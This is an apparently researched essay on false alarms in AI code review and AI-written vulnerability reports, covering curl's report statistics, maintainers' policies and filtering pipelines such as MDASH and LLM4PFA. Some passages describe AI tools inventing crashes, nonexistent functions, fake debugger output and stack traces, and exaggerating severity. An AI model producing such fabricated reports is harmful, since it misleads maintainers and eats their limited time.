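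OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Developers act on 46% of those comments, against 53% for human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's work. The gap could mean that more of the comments on Codex's code are wrong, or that people are less inclined to improve code they didn't write. The reviewer may also be worse at judging that code. In a separate test on bugs that people had already confirmed, it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's.

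### How false alarms affect attention

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured how repeated false alarms affect people's responses. They distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm goes off, from reliance, the tendency to assume that all is well when it is silent. Ideally, compliance would depend only on the alarm's precision, and reliance only on how often nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent.

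It is sensible for developers to act less often on flags that are usually wrong. But they can't tell which flags are correct without checking them, so ignoring more flags also means ignoring more real problems. Experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that misses lowered only reliance (trusting the system when it raises no alarm), as expected, but false alarms lowered both reliance and compliance (acting on alarms). If the same holds for code review, developers with a noisy tool will also trust it less when it raises no flags, and may spend time rechecking code that it passed.

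Catching more bugs may not lead to more fixes if developers act on a smaller share of the flags. Suppose a quiet setting raises 60 true flags a month and developers act on 80% of them, fixing 48 bugs. A noisier setting that raises 80 true flags leads to more fixes only if developers act on more than 60% of them. If they act on half, they fix 40 bugs. A team that changes its cutoff should track the share of true flags developers act on as well as the number of flags.

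In a meta-analysis, Wickens and Dixon (2007) proposed a break-even point near 70% reliability for automated aids, below which people did worse with the aid than without it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites the same work for a threshold of around 75%, so the break-even point is best read as roughly 70–75%. Above that range, people with a good aid did better than they would have alone, but not as well as if they had always followed it.

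People may keep depending on the aid below the threshold even though they would do better to ignore it, so this range doesn't measure what they tolerate. Developers' continued use of a tool therefore doesn't prove that it does more good than harm.

The share of flags that are false depends on how common problems are as well as on an aid's reliability, so 70% reliability doesn't mean that 30% of flags may be false. The 75% threshold corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of 1.35, where sensitivity measures how well an aid separates problems from harmless cases. An aid that catches 75% of problems and flags 25% of harmless cases has this sensitivity. If half of all cases are problems, 75% of its flags are true, but if only 1% are problems, about 3% of its flags are true, even though its reliability is unchanged.

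The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had a similar problem when it sought an accuracy standard for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software's measured accuracy could be very high or very low depending on the method of analysis. To apply the 70% figure to bug-finding, one would first have to define what counts as a case and establish how common real bugs are. Even then, the figure would come from experiments with other kinds of tasks.

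### Where people put up with noisy tools

Some developers accept far more false alarms than Google's limit allows. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, recalls that when he was a graduate student working on static analysis tools, the accepted view was that nobody would use one with many false alarms. He had since noticed people in various projects working through large numbers of them in case any were real. He quotes a description of an extremely expensive tool that missed obvious bugs and flagged good code, both apparently at random, but was still worth buying if it caught bugs that people missed. One reader, who thought he recognized the tool, agreed with the description and called the tool "the bane of my existence". The source is a short blog post and gives no figures.

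Facebook's practice gives better evidence that tolerance for false alarms rises with the harm a missed bug could do. The company accepts more missed problems in style advice than in checks for crashes, and it accepts the most false alarms where a bug could expose users' private data or let an attacker in. It also sends these flags to different people. Zoncolan, its tool for security and privacy bugs, alerts the security engineer on call, who decides whether to comment on the developer's change. Other security specialists sort through its alarms across the whole codebase. Even with this higher tolerance, over 80% of Zoncolan's reports led to some action, and the tool detected 43.3% of Facebook's severe security bugs.

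Google similarly keeps some noisier analyses out of code review and offers them in its code browser, where they stay hidden unless a team turns them on. Dedicated cleanup or security teams then go through the results. Checking flags is their job, so it doesn't interrupt them as it would a developer trying to finish a change.

The effort needed to dismiss a false alarm also matters. Christakis and Bird asked developers whether they would be more willing to deal with false positives that are easy to recognize or false positives from a tool analyzing critical code, and 55% chose the first. Someone can glance at fifty warnings about unused variables in a few minutes, but fifty long vulnerability reports written by an AI model could take weeks to check.

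A team can therefore keep the false-alarm rate for ordinary code review comments near Google's limit and send less certain security flags to specialists. If catching a vulnerability saves 40 hours, checking a flag takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10, a flag is worth checking when it has at least about a 1% chance of being right. A specialist could check about 95 false flags for every true one without losing time overall. But few people would probably stay alert through that many, and the figures from Google, Facebook and OpenAI all come from tools with lower false-alarm rates.

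## How people respond to reports they cannot easily check

If a specialist can check a flag in 15 minutes, checking is worthwhile even when a great many flags are false. Written vulnerability reports take much longer to check. Suppose each report takes eight hours, while catching a vulnerability still saves 40 hours and a false alarm still wastes another 10 minutes. The break-even probability then rises from about 1% to about 20%. The open-source project curl has published unusually detailed figures on the reports it receives. Roughly 15% of those reports turn out to describe a vulnerability.

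### Cheap to write and costly to refute

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides of a talk by curl's lead developer, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding, reviewing them all would cost $128,000. That is about 9 cents to produce each finding and $36 to check it. Contrast Security sells security software, and the 30 minutes is an assumption. Stenberg estimates that checking a report to curl takes longer, from hours to days.

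Before language models, a long and detailed report usually meant that someone had spent time on it, so a program's maintainers could treat detail as a rough sign of quality. A model can now produce that detail even when there is no bug. One report in Stenberg's slides described a crash that doesn't happen, attributed it to a nonexistent function, and included invented debugger output.

To check a report properly, a maintainer has to do most of the following:

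1. Read it and work out what it claims. One report that curl received in December 2025 was 736 lines long.
2. Find the code in question and see whether it behaves as described.
3. Trigger the problem, either with the reporter's proof of concept (a runnable demonstration, which Stenberg calls a reproducer) or by writing one.
4. Compare the result with the documentation, since many reports to curl describe behavior that the documentation already warns about.
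5. Decide whether an attacker could use the problem, and whether any real application would meet the conditions.
6. For a real vulnerability, set its severity, find the first affected version, write a fix and a test, and publish an advisory.

A crudely invented report may fail at step 2. Stenberg finds that better reports take more time because the doubt arises at step 5 instead, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

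Refuting a report can be harder than confirming it. OpenSSL, which maintains a widely used encryption library, makes this point in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. One working attack proves that a flaw is exploitable, but someone trying to prove that it isn't has to rule out every setting and program that might expose it.

A dispute at curl shows how long it can take to settle whether a bug is a vulnerability. Curl wrongly accepted certain security certificates for host names that begin with a dot. The team fixed the bug on December 8, 2025, but decided it wasn't a vulnerability, because such names are illegal in the internet's naming system and an attack would need several other unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles disputes over CVEs (entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities). MITRE asked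 the curl team for its reasoning three times before agreeing with the team on June 24, 2026, more than six months after the fix.

### Invented reports at curl, and what replaced them

curl transfers data over the internet, and its library runs in an estimated thirty billion installations. Stenberg has described the project's security work in talks, weekly emails and blog posts, which he collects under *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* and, for security, *Category Archives*.

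The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. Six years later, Stenberg's *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in* listed 520 reports. Of these, 78 were confirmed vulnerabilities, 104 were bugs with no security impact, and 11 were "AI slop", the common name for invented or worthless AI output. Most of the other 327 were invalid for more ordinary reasons. A low rate of true reports was therefore normal at curl before AI-written reports became common.

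The load grew during 2025. In *Daniel's week* of December 27, 2025, his weekly email, Stenberg reported nine submissions in a week. One was a vulnerability, and some took a long time to debunk. In the email of January 16, 2026, he described seven reports within sixteen hours, some of which were real bugs but none a vulnerability. In slides from February, he estimated that 30–70% of submissions were invented, and noted that the exact rate was hard to assess. By then the team was banning and publicly shaming people who sent invented reports.

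In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the curl project would stop paying for vulnerability reports on January 31. The project also moved reporting from HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports, to GitHub, where it keeps its code. Fewer reports arrived at first, but according to the email of February 12, 2026, some were still invented. GitHub was poorly suited to handling the reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1 without resuming payments.

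By April 22, when Stenberg published *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he no longer considered invented reports a problem. Reports overall were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Stenberg told the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen that the main cause of the change was better tools, rather than the end of the payments, since many other projects saw the same change. His evidence for those projects comes partly from a social media poll that he calls unscientific, but the respondents included developers from the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python.

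Stenberg's October slides again describe a low rate of invented reports and many reports that are technically correct but wrong about security. In November, he said that about 43% of 2026 reports were "just a bug", for comparison with the results of OSS Scanner, a service from the AI company Anthropic that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service had sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5.

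| What the report described | 520 reports, 2019 to 2025 | Reports in 2026 | 45 scanner findings, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 15% | 15–16% (in April) | 11% |
| A bug, but not a vulnerability | 20% | about 43% | 80% |
| Neither | 65% | about 40% | 9% |

The two figures for 2026 cover different periods, so the remaining 40% is approximate, and it may include duplicates of real problems. The 11% is also slightly too low for a fair comparison, because the curl project had become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability. Even so, the share of reports that described real bugs rose sharply, while the share that described vulnerabilities barely changed.

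### More work from better reports

The improvement made the maintainers' position worse. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a post from May in which Stenberg said reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. In the email of October 24, 2026, Stenberg put the figure at about ten a day. At two hours each, ten reports take 20 hours. Stenberg described a security team of seven in 2025, and its members also have a program to develop.

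curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers went back to features and documentation they had neglected, and Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency required a CVE during the month. He couldn't yet tell whether attackers had benefited, though he thought it unlikely.

Many people have advised Stenberg to ignore AI-written reports. Stenberg (2026) answers in *ignore the slop* that this would leave users exposed to real flaws, and that he and some colleagues have contracts to supply secure releases. The curl team also can't quietly drop minor vulnerabilities, because a reporter can appeal to the CVE program and get an entry assigned anyway. By mid-November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In April, Stenberg had expected closer to 50 for the whole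 year.

The curl project's next step was to ask people, starting October 26, to post low- and medium-severity reports on its open issue tracker. It keeps only the more serious reports private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says the team could quickly place over 90% of past submissions below high severity. He hopes outsiders will help assess and fix the minor flaws, but attackers will also have slightly more time to exploit them.

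### Four reasons why nothing happens

A developer may not act on a report because it is false, because it describes a real bug that isn't a security problem, because it duplicates an earlier report, or because nobody has time to deal with it. Under Google's definition, the report is an effective false positive in each of these cases. Eliminating the tool's factual mistakes would remove only the false reports.

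One of the scanner's 45 findings had the problem backward, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Three more weren't bugs. In May, a report produced with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the curl team accepted one. Of the other four, three described limits that curl already documents, and one was an ordinary bug.

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 identified real bugs, a precision of 91%, but only 5 identified vulnerabilities, a precision of 11%. The other 36 bugs had no security impact. Filtering out all four false reports would have raised the precision for bugs to 100% but the precision for vulnerabilities only to 12%, and the maintainers would still have had 41 reports to assess.

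Removing the other 36 would take a filter that can tell vulnerabilities from other bugs. Stenberg says AI tools are still bad at this, and so are human reporters. Even he sometimes finds the distinction unclear. In April he confirmed a vulnerability and then retracted it as just a bug, according to *Daniel's week* of April 18, 2026. Such a filter would also hide bugs that curl wants to fix. It would be better for the project to receive these in the ordinary queue, labeled as bugs.

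If five people run the same tool and report the same real vulnerability, all five reports are true. The tool's precision is the same as if one person had reported it, but the maintainers have four duplicates to read and answer. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-distribution program HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row. More accurate tools could produce more duplicates, because they should find the same bugs when run on the same code.

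Filtering out false reports may not be enough when a team lacks time to handle the real ones. Thirteen days after the scanner's email arrived, curl still hadn't dealt with 11 of the reported bugs, all of them real. Suppose a team receives 50 reports a week, 10 of them false, and can handle 30. If a filter removes the false ones, the backlog still grows by 10 a week instead of 20. OpenSSL received about nine security reports and inquiries a month in 2025, and has since received as many as 70 a month. Even if half of those 70 were false and a filter caught them all, 35 would remain, nearly four times the 2025 monthly average.

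Companies that check findings before reporting them, as Anthropic and Microsoft do, can spare maintainers false reports, but maintainers still need time to handle the remaining ones. The lack of time would be less of a problem if there were more maintainers, if reports came with a usable fix, or if projects set a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability, as curl has done. Stenberg defends the stricter standard by arguing that each new CVE makes security teams all over the world update their software, which takes time even if the flaw would never have harmed anyone.

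### How GitHub, Linux, Google and GNOME responded

GitHub tightened the rules of its own bounty program in May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, a complete submission must now include a working proof of concept that demonstrates exploitation and concrete security impact. People who use AI must validate its findings before submitting them. If a report falls into a category already listed as ineligible, GitHub will close it as not applicable, which may lower the reporter's HackerOne reputation score. These rules address both false reports and harmless bugs.

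Linux has more trouble with duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same things with the same tools. He told people who report bugs to assume that someone else had already found any bug an AI tool showed them. He said they should read the documentation and write a patch if they wanted to add something of value.

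Requiring proof does little to prevent duplicate reports, since five people can each send a working demonstration of the same bug. A public list of known problems, like the one curl has now opened for minor vulnerabilities, at least lets honest reporters check whether a bug is already known. Tarreau is also giving up embargoes, the periods in which developers keep a flaw secret while they fix it. He considers them pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find again the next day.

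Google's response was the most drastic. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that the company stopped accepting new submissions to its open-source bounty program on October 1, 2026, after a large increase in invalid and irrelevant reports, many of them apparently AI-generated, and will reconsider in early 2027. Stenberg, by contrast, describes mostly accurate reports. Google paid for reports and curl no longer did, so the two programs may have attracted different people. "Invalid" may also include real bugs that fell outside Google's rules.

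In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026), Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the Linux desktop GNOME, argues against rejecting such reports. Some GNOME maintainers had prohibited AI-generated text in issue reports. Catanzaro replies that AI now writes the overwhelming majority of vulnerability reports, so banning AI text comes close to banning vulnerability reports. He adds that attackers can run the same scans and will find the vulnerabilities whose reports maintainers reject. He wants projects that keep the ban to leave GNOME's code-hosting site and says GNOME should no longer depend on them.

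He concedes that, in his experience, the reports are too long, often exaggerate the severity, and sometimes contain fabricated data such as fake stack traces, the lists of function calls that lead to a crash. He also concedes that even good reports can overwhelm volunteers in large numbers. His argument is strongest against judging a report by who or what wrote it, because at GNOME and curl authorship is no longer a good guide to whether a report is true. The argument is less useful to a maintainer who is willing to consider every report but only has time for half of them.

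Catanzaro also objects to asking people to rewrite AI reports in their own words. Someone who finds 100 security bugs, which he considers a realistic number for one GNOME project, could spend months rewriting the reports. He argues that reporting is a voluntary service, and that people asked to do more will mostly stop or publish their findings elsewhere. In his guide to reporters, Stenberg makes a smaller request, that a human write a short opening paragraph. He thinks someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences doesn't understand it well enough to report it.

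### What a demand for proof costs

Requiring a proof of concept lets maintainers quickly reject invented reports, because the demonstration won't work. It also shifts work to the reporter, who has more time to spare. Stenberg points out in his guide that curl's maintainers need a reproducer anyway, to understand the problem and test the fix, so a reporter who omits it leaves that work to them. AI has made the requirement much easier to meet. Stenberg says writing a reproducer used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work but now takes "just a prompt or two".

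On September 15, 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that let a malicious server interfere with memory the program had already freed. The report included a complete environment in which the curl team could watch the attack happen. The team confirmed the problem within hours and moved its next release two weeks earlier. Stenberg ranks the flaw among the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time.

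A reproducer shows that a behavior occurs, but not that it is a vulnerability. The November findings came with reproducers too, and most of them were still ordinary bugs. Stenberg complains about AI tools that combine options in ways no real application would, then treat the odd result as a vulnerability. GitHub's rule is stricter because it also requires reports to show security impact, and that requirement is the one most likely to exclude reports of real flaws.

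Some flaws appear only with unlucky timing, or on a type of machine that the reporter doesn't have. Stenberg says one advantage of AI tools is that they can check code for platforms his team can't otherwise analyze, and findings of that kind are especially hard to demonstrate. An attacker could use even the September flaw to run code only if the upload was roughly the right size, memory was laid out in a particular way and several other conditions held. Most attempts would only crash curl. A less skilled reporter might have found the same mistake but shown only the crash, and a program that insists on a working exploit could have rejected that report.

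Whether maintainers should require a proof of concept depends partly on how much time they have. Suppose that 10 of 100 reports describe real vulnerabilities, and that 60 reports, including 2 of the real ones, lack a proof of concept. At two hours per report, refusing to read those 60 saves 120 hours but misses two vulnerabilities, or one for every 60 hours saved. If the team had time to read everything, the requirement is worthwhile only if missing a vulnerability does less harm than losing 60 hours of the team's time, which is doubtful for software as widely used as curl.

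If the team has time for only 40 reports, it would find 4 real vulnerabilities on average by choosing reports at random, but 8 by reading the 40 that come with proof. It therefore gains from reading those first. It doesn't have to reject the others, because it can return to them in a quiet week or give them a small fixed share of its time.

The risk that honest reporters will leave is harder to measure. Catanzaro cites his own reluctance to spend time on rewriting, but has no count of people who stopped reporting. Reports to curl increased after it stopped paying for them, so money evidently wasn't what kept most reporters there, but this doesn't show how they would react to extra work. Shubham Shah, a well-known security researcher, gave a different reason to leave. He said that programs swamped with AI reports now take much longer to review real ones, and that some treat him as if he had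 no track record. He couldn't see himself continuing to send original research to programs he had helped for a decade.

A reporter's track record can substitute for some of the proof. The security company AISLE had been sending curl accurate findings for most of a year when Stenberg asked it for a full review in late August 2026. AISLE (2026) reports that curl accepted 28 of the 29 findings the company submitted that month. A maintainer who knows this can reasonably open AISLE's next report before a stranger's, even if neither includes a demonstration. New reporters have no track record, so a project that relies on track records still needs to read some of the reports from newcomers.

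## Removing false findings before anyone sees them

Whoever runs a scanner can do much of the checking that maintainers would otherwise have to do. Several companies that use AI to search for vulnerabilities now do this in steps. A scanner generates candidates, a second model challenges each one, and software merges duplicates. A test then runs the code to try to trigger the problem, and a person checks the remaining findings before the company sends a report. Each step can remove real findings along with false ones, and nobody learns about the lost bugs unless someone reviews the discarded findings.

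### What each step removes and loses

The first step limits recall for the whole process, because no later step can recover a bug that the scanner never raised. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them* (2026) describes a project in which researchers at Forescout, a security company, used Anthropic's Claude models and 32 scanning rules to search ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over networks. They confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them new, but the system rediscovered only 33 of the 82 known vulnerabilities used for comparison. It did best on memory errors and had more trouble with flaws in logic or design, such as supposedly random values that an attacker could predict. The scanner may have raised some of the 49 missed vulnerabilities before a later step rejected them.

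GitHub's Security Lab tries to prevent some false findings before its AI agents start looking for bugs. In an interview for Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), Peter Stöckli of GitHub explains that the agents first record what each part of a program is for. A function that runs commands may be doing what its developers intended, and an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach it. But if an agent records the wrong purpose, a real flaw can be mistaken for intended behavior.

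Having a second model challenge each candidate finding removes those where the code looks dangerous but something elsewhere makes it safe. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialized AI agents running on several models. Some agents raise candidates, and others, called debaters, argue over whether an attacker could reach and exploit each one. This step can reject real bugs when the evidence is spread across files. In one Windows flaw that MDASH found, a service freed the same memory twice, and the relevant code was in six files. A debater that saw only one of those files would probably have rejected the finding.

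Merging duplicates reduced Forescout's 362 initial findings to 312. MDASH groups findings that amount to the same problem, such as those that one patch would fix. Merging saves checking time, but it raises precision only if false findings have more duplicates than real ones. It can also mistake two bugs in similar code for one. The second bug then disappears from the queue, and a developer who fixes the first may not notice it.

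Running the code removes reports of flaws that don't exist. Anthropic's OSS Scanner builds a program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory misuse, then writes and runs tests for suspected flaws. The maintainer of radare2, a program for analyzing compiled software, received 372 of its reports, with tests and crash logs. He writes in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) that he could test every one and found no false positives. The scanner did less well at curl, where most of its findings were bugs with no security impact.

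This step loses real bugs that are hard to trigger. An attacker can exploit another of the Windows flaws only within a narrow window of time, so a test could easily fail to trigger it. Microsoft also tested MDASH on CyberGym, a benchmark in which systems try to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Some otherwise sound attempts failed because MDASH had prepared its input for the wrong testing tool. For CLFS, the Windows component that manages log files, the company wrote an extension that builds the special files needed to trigger a flaw. A pipeline that treats every failed attempt as a false finding will lose such bugs, so it is safer to put unreproduced findings in a separate queue.

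Human checking usually takes the most time. Forescout's automated analysis took about 10 hours and its validation about 80, or roughly 15 minutes for each of the 312 candidates and 48 minutes for each confirmed vulnerability. At GitHub, the researcher also decides whether a real bug is worth reporting as a vulnerability, which addresses the most common fault in the reports curl receives. A hurried checker can dismiss real bugs. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* reports that the Chinese company Tencent guards against this by having a second person recheck every alarm the first person called false. Five interviewed developers and reviewers estimated that each check takes about 10 minutes, so a false alarm takes about 20 because it is checked twice.

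Even confirmed bugs can go unreported. Forescout reported 54 of its 66 new vulnerabilities to developers and maintainers, and some of the affected products no longer have a vendor to fix them. GitHub's researchers include a proof of concept in every report, send it from their own accounts so maintainers know whom to ask, and help with the fix. Stöckli believes these practices contribute to the lab's fix rate, which he puts at 95%.

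### A worked example with two reviewers

Suppose a scanner flags 1,000 candidate bugs, of which 100 are real. A first model reviewer keeps 90% of the real bugs and 20% of the false findings. A second reviewer, tested alone on the same 1,000 candidates, keeps 90% of the real bugs and 10% of the false findings. The benefit of running the second reviewer after the first depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

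| | Real bugs left | False findings left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 900 | 10% | 100% |
| After the first reviewer | 90 | 180 | 33% | 90% |
| After the second, if mistakes are independent | 81 | 18 | 82% | 81% |
| After the second, if mistakes overlap fully | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |

If the two reviewers make independent mistakes, the second removes 90% of the 180 false findings that the first accepted. If their mistakes overlap fully, the first reviewer has also accepted all 90 of the false findings that the second would accept, so the second removes only half of the 180. In that case both reviewers also reject the same ten real bugs, so recall stays at 90%.

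Overlap therefore lowers precision but keeps nine more real bugs. If checking a flag takes 15 minutes and a false one wastes another 10, the 72 extra false findings take 30 hours of labor. The extra work is worthwhile if catching each of the nine bugs saves more than about three and a half hours. For less serious bugs, the team is better off with a reviewer whose mistakes are independent. It could also make that reviewer less strict to recover some of the lost bugs.

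A team can measure how much two reviewers overlap by testing the second on candidates that the first has passed. In the example, the second reviewer removes 90% of false findings from the scanner's raw output but only 50% of those the first reviewer missed. A team that tested it only on raw output would greatly overestimate how many false findings it would remove after the first review.

MDASH uses a mixture of models partly because two different models should share fewer mistakes than two copies of the same model. Microsoft treats a candidate as more credible when a debater can't refute it. In the example, passing the first reviewer multiplies the odds that a finding is real by 4.5. Executing code gives more independent evidence than another model's opinion. But if the model that raised the candidate also writes the test, the candidate and the test can both rest on the same wrong idea of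 what an attacker could do.

The recall figures in the table cover only the bugs among the candidates. If the scanner had flagged only half the bugs in the code, 81% recall after both reviewers would mean finding about 40% of all the bugs.

### Language models as filters for static analysis

Tencent's data shows how many real bugs this kind of filter can drop. The study used 433 alarms from the company's advertising software, and 105 of them were real bugs. The researchers excluded other records, often because the code was incomplete. With those included, more than 90% of the alarms were false.

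The best filter, LLM4PFA, combines a language model with conventional program analysis. The analysis finds the conditions that must hold for the program to get from the start of the suspected problem to the point where it would fail, and the model judges whether those conditions can all hold at once. The next table gives approximate counts calculated from the published rates.

| Filter | Real bugs kept, of 105 | False alarms left, of 328 | Precision |
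|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 328 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted to reason step by step | 99 | 246 | 29% |
| LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 92 | 19 | 83% |
| LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | 79 | 6 | 93% |

Across the four models tested, LLM4PFA removed 94–98% of the false alarms but also 12–25% of the real bugs, or 13 to 26 of the 105. The GPT-4o version has the highest precision in the table, but switching to Claude keeps about 13 more real bugs and 13 more false alarms, so each extra flag has about a 50% chance of being real. The extra flags are worth showing if the break-even probability is 19%, as in the earlier example of a bug that takes up two hours, but not if it is 62.5%, as for the minor bug.

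With Claude, the LLM4PFA filter saves reviewers from 309 false alarms but drops 13 real bugs. At 25 minutes per false alarm, that saves about 129 hours, or ten hours for each lost bug. If a team would rather spend ten more hours on review than miss a bug, and has time to check all 433 alarms, it should do so without the filter. Otherwise, the filter is worth using, since it takes at most a minute and costs at most 12 cents per alarm.

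The filters could perform worse on everyday alarms than on the test set. If 90% of alarms were false, as Tencent's fuller records suggest, the precision of LLM4PFA with Claude would fall from 83% to about 63% at the same error rates. The different mix of bugs could also lower performance. Most of the language-model filters did best on division by zero, which makes up 36% of the test set but only about 10% of Tencent's recorded warnings. They did worst on null pointers, where a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist, and these make up 31% of the test set but about 52% of the warnings.

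The study also tested LineVul, an older machine-learning detector, which was 76% accurate only because it classified every alarm as false, including those for all 105 real bugs.

*QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) reports a much smaller loss when a language model reviews the findings of Semgrep, a conventional security scanner. On 2,740 Java test cases, the review cut false positives from 560 to 64 and lowered recall by 3.1%. The cases come from a synthetic benchmark, so they are probably easier to judge than Tencent's code, where long contexts and chains of conditions caused many of the models' errors.

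QASecClaw also keeps the original finding if the model times out or gives an unreadable answer. This safeguard is useful because a filter that discarded findings whenever the model failed could appear to work very well during an outage, when it would be removing real findings along with the false alarms.

### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

Many scans produce more candidates than people can check, so their published totals are easy to misread. *Project Glasswing*, a May 2026 update from Anthropic, reports on a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects with the company's Mythos Preview model. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed some of the findings the model had rated high or critical in severity.

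| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Rated high or critical and assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed and found real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |

Reviewers had assessed only 7.6% of the scanner's 23,019 candidates, and 90.6% of those they assessed were real. Dividing the 1,587 real findings by all 23,019 candidates gives about 7%, but this isn't the scanner's precision, because it treats every unassessed candidate as false. If reviewers had assessed twice as many and found the same share to be real, the figure would have doubled without any change in the scanner.

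Precision can be calculated only from the findings that someone checked. Of those, 90.6% were real vulnerabilities of any severity, and 62.4% were real and as serious as the model claimed. For a team that wants only serious flaws, about 38% of the flags would therefore be false alarms. Neither figure covers the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, which could be more or less reliable.

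Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities by applying the 62.4% to all 6,202 high- and critical-rated candidates. This assumes that the unassessed findings resemble the assessed ones. If the firms started with the findings that looked most convincing, the projection is too high.

By May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 reports without human vetting, at their request. The model rated 175 of these high or critical. Skipping that check can make sense when maintainers know their code well enough to check a finding faster than an outside firm could. Other maintainers, already short of time, asked Anthropic to slow down. By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

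The total had reached 37,966 findings by November. Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of them, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that it had withdrawn. Anthropic now claimed that 94.2% of its findings were true. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, questions how that rate treats duplicates and withdrawals. The treatment of duplicates makes a large difference, because excluding them and the withdrawn findings leaves at most 72% of the ledger's entries as separate vulnerabilities.

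### Microsoft's MDASH and the GitHub pilot

Microsoft reports that the MDASH system found all 21 bugs planted in StorageDrive, a private sample driver, and raised no false alarms. Microsoft chose the driver because language models couldn't have seen it in training. But this was a single run, and even if one flag in ten were false on average, all 21 flags would be true about 11% of the time. Production code also usually has far fewer bugs for its size, so a scanner has more chances to raise a false alarm for each real bug.

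Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components with known vulnerabilities. It found 96% of the 28 past cases in CLFS and all 7 in the component that handles internet traffic. These tests measure recall, not how often MDASH raises false alarms. Microsoft cautions that the samples are small and that the results don't predict how many future bugs the system will find.

In May, MDASH had also helped find 16 new Windows vulnerabilities. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out that Microsoft didn't publish the system's false-positive rates or the number of candidates behind those 16. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how many findings the debaters and tests rejected, or how many of the rejected findings were real vulnerabilities.

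Zhang (2026) reports in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* that Microsoft's work with MDASH led to 59 bug reports, 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that give a local user full control of a machine. The number of merged fixes is 64% of the number of reports, and the number of CVEs is 56%, but neither percentage measures precision, because a real bug may not qualify for a CVE or may still be waiting for a fix.

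NewsBreak's *Microsoft Systems Down, Shares Fall After Hours, Planes Grounded*, a repost hostile to Microsoft, quotes the company as reporting that this scan produced 26,502 raw findings from part of the kernel. Dividing 59 by that number gives 0.2%, but like Anthropic's 7%, this is not a precision. To judge the filtering, one would need to know how many of the other findings were duplicates, how many had been shown to be false, and how many nobody had examined. Checking a random sample of the discards would then give an estimate of the real bugs lost.

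GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried a more labor-intensive version in a pilot that they described in November 2026. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then verified the findings by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project.

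A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, even 2,000 raw findings would have taken maintainers at least 1,000 hours to read, compared with 50 to 99 hours for the 99 reports. By November 15, the projects had fixed 55 of the reported vulnerabilities and released 14 of the fixes. A maintainer of Netty, another of the projects, said the hard part was now having time to fix vulnerabilities rather than finding them.

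### From CriticGPT to OpenAI's reviewer

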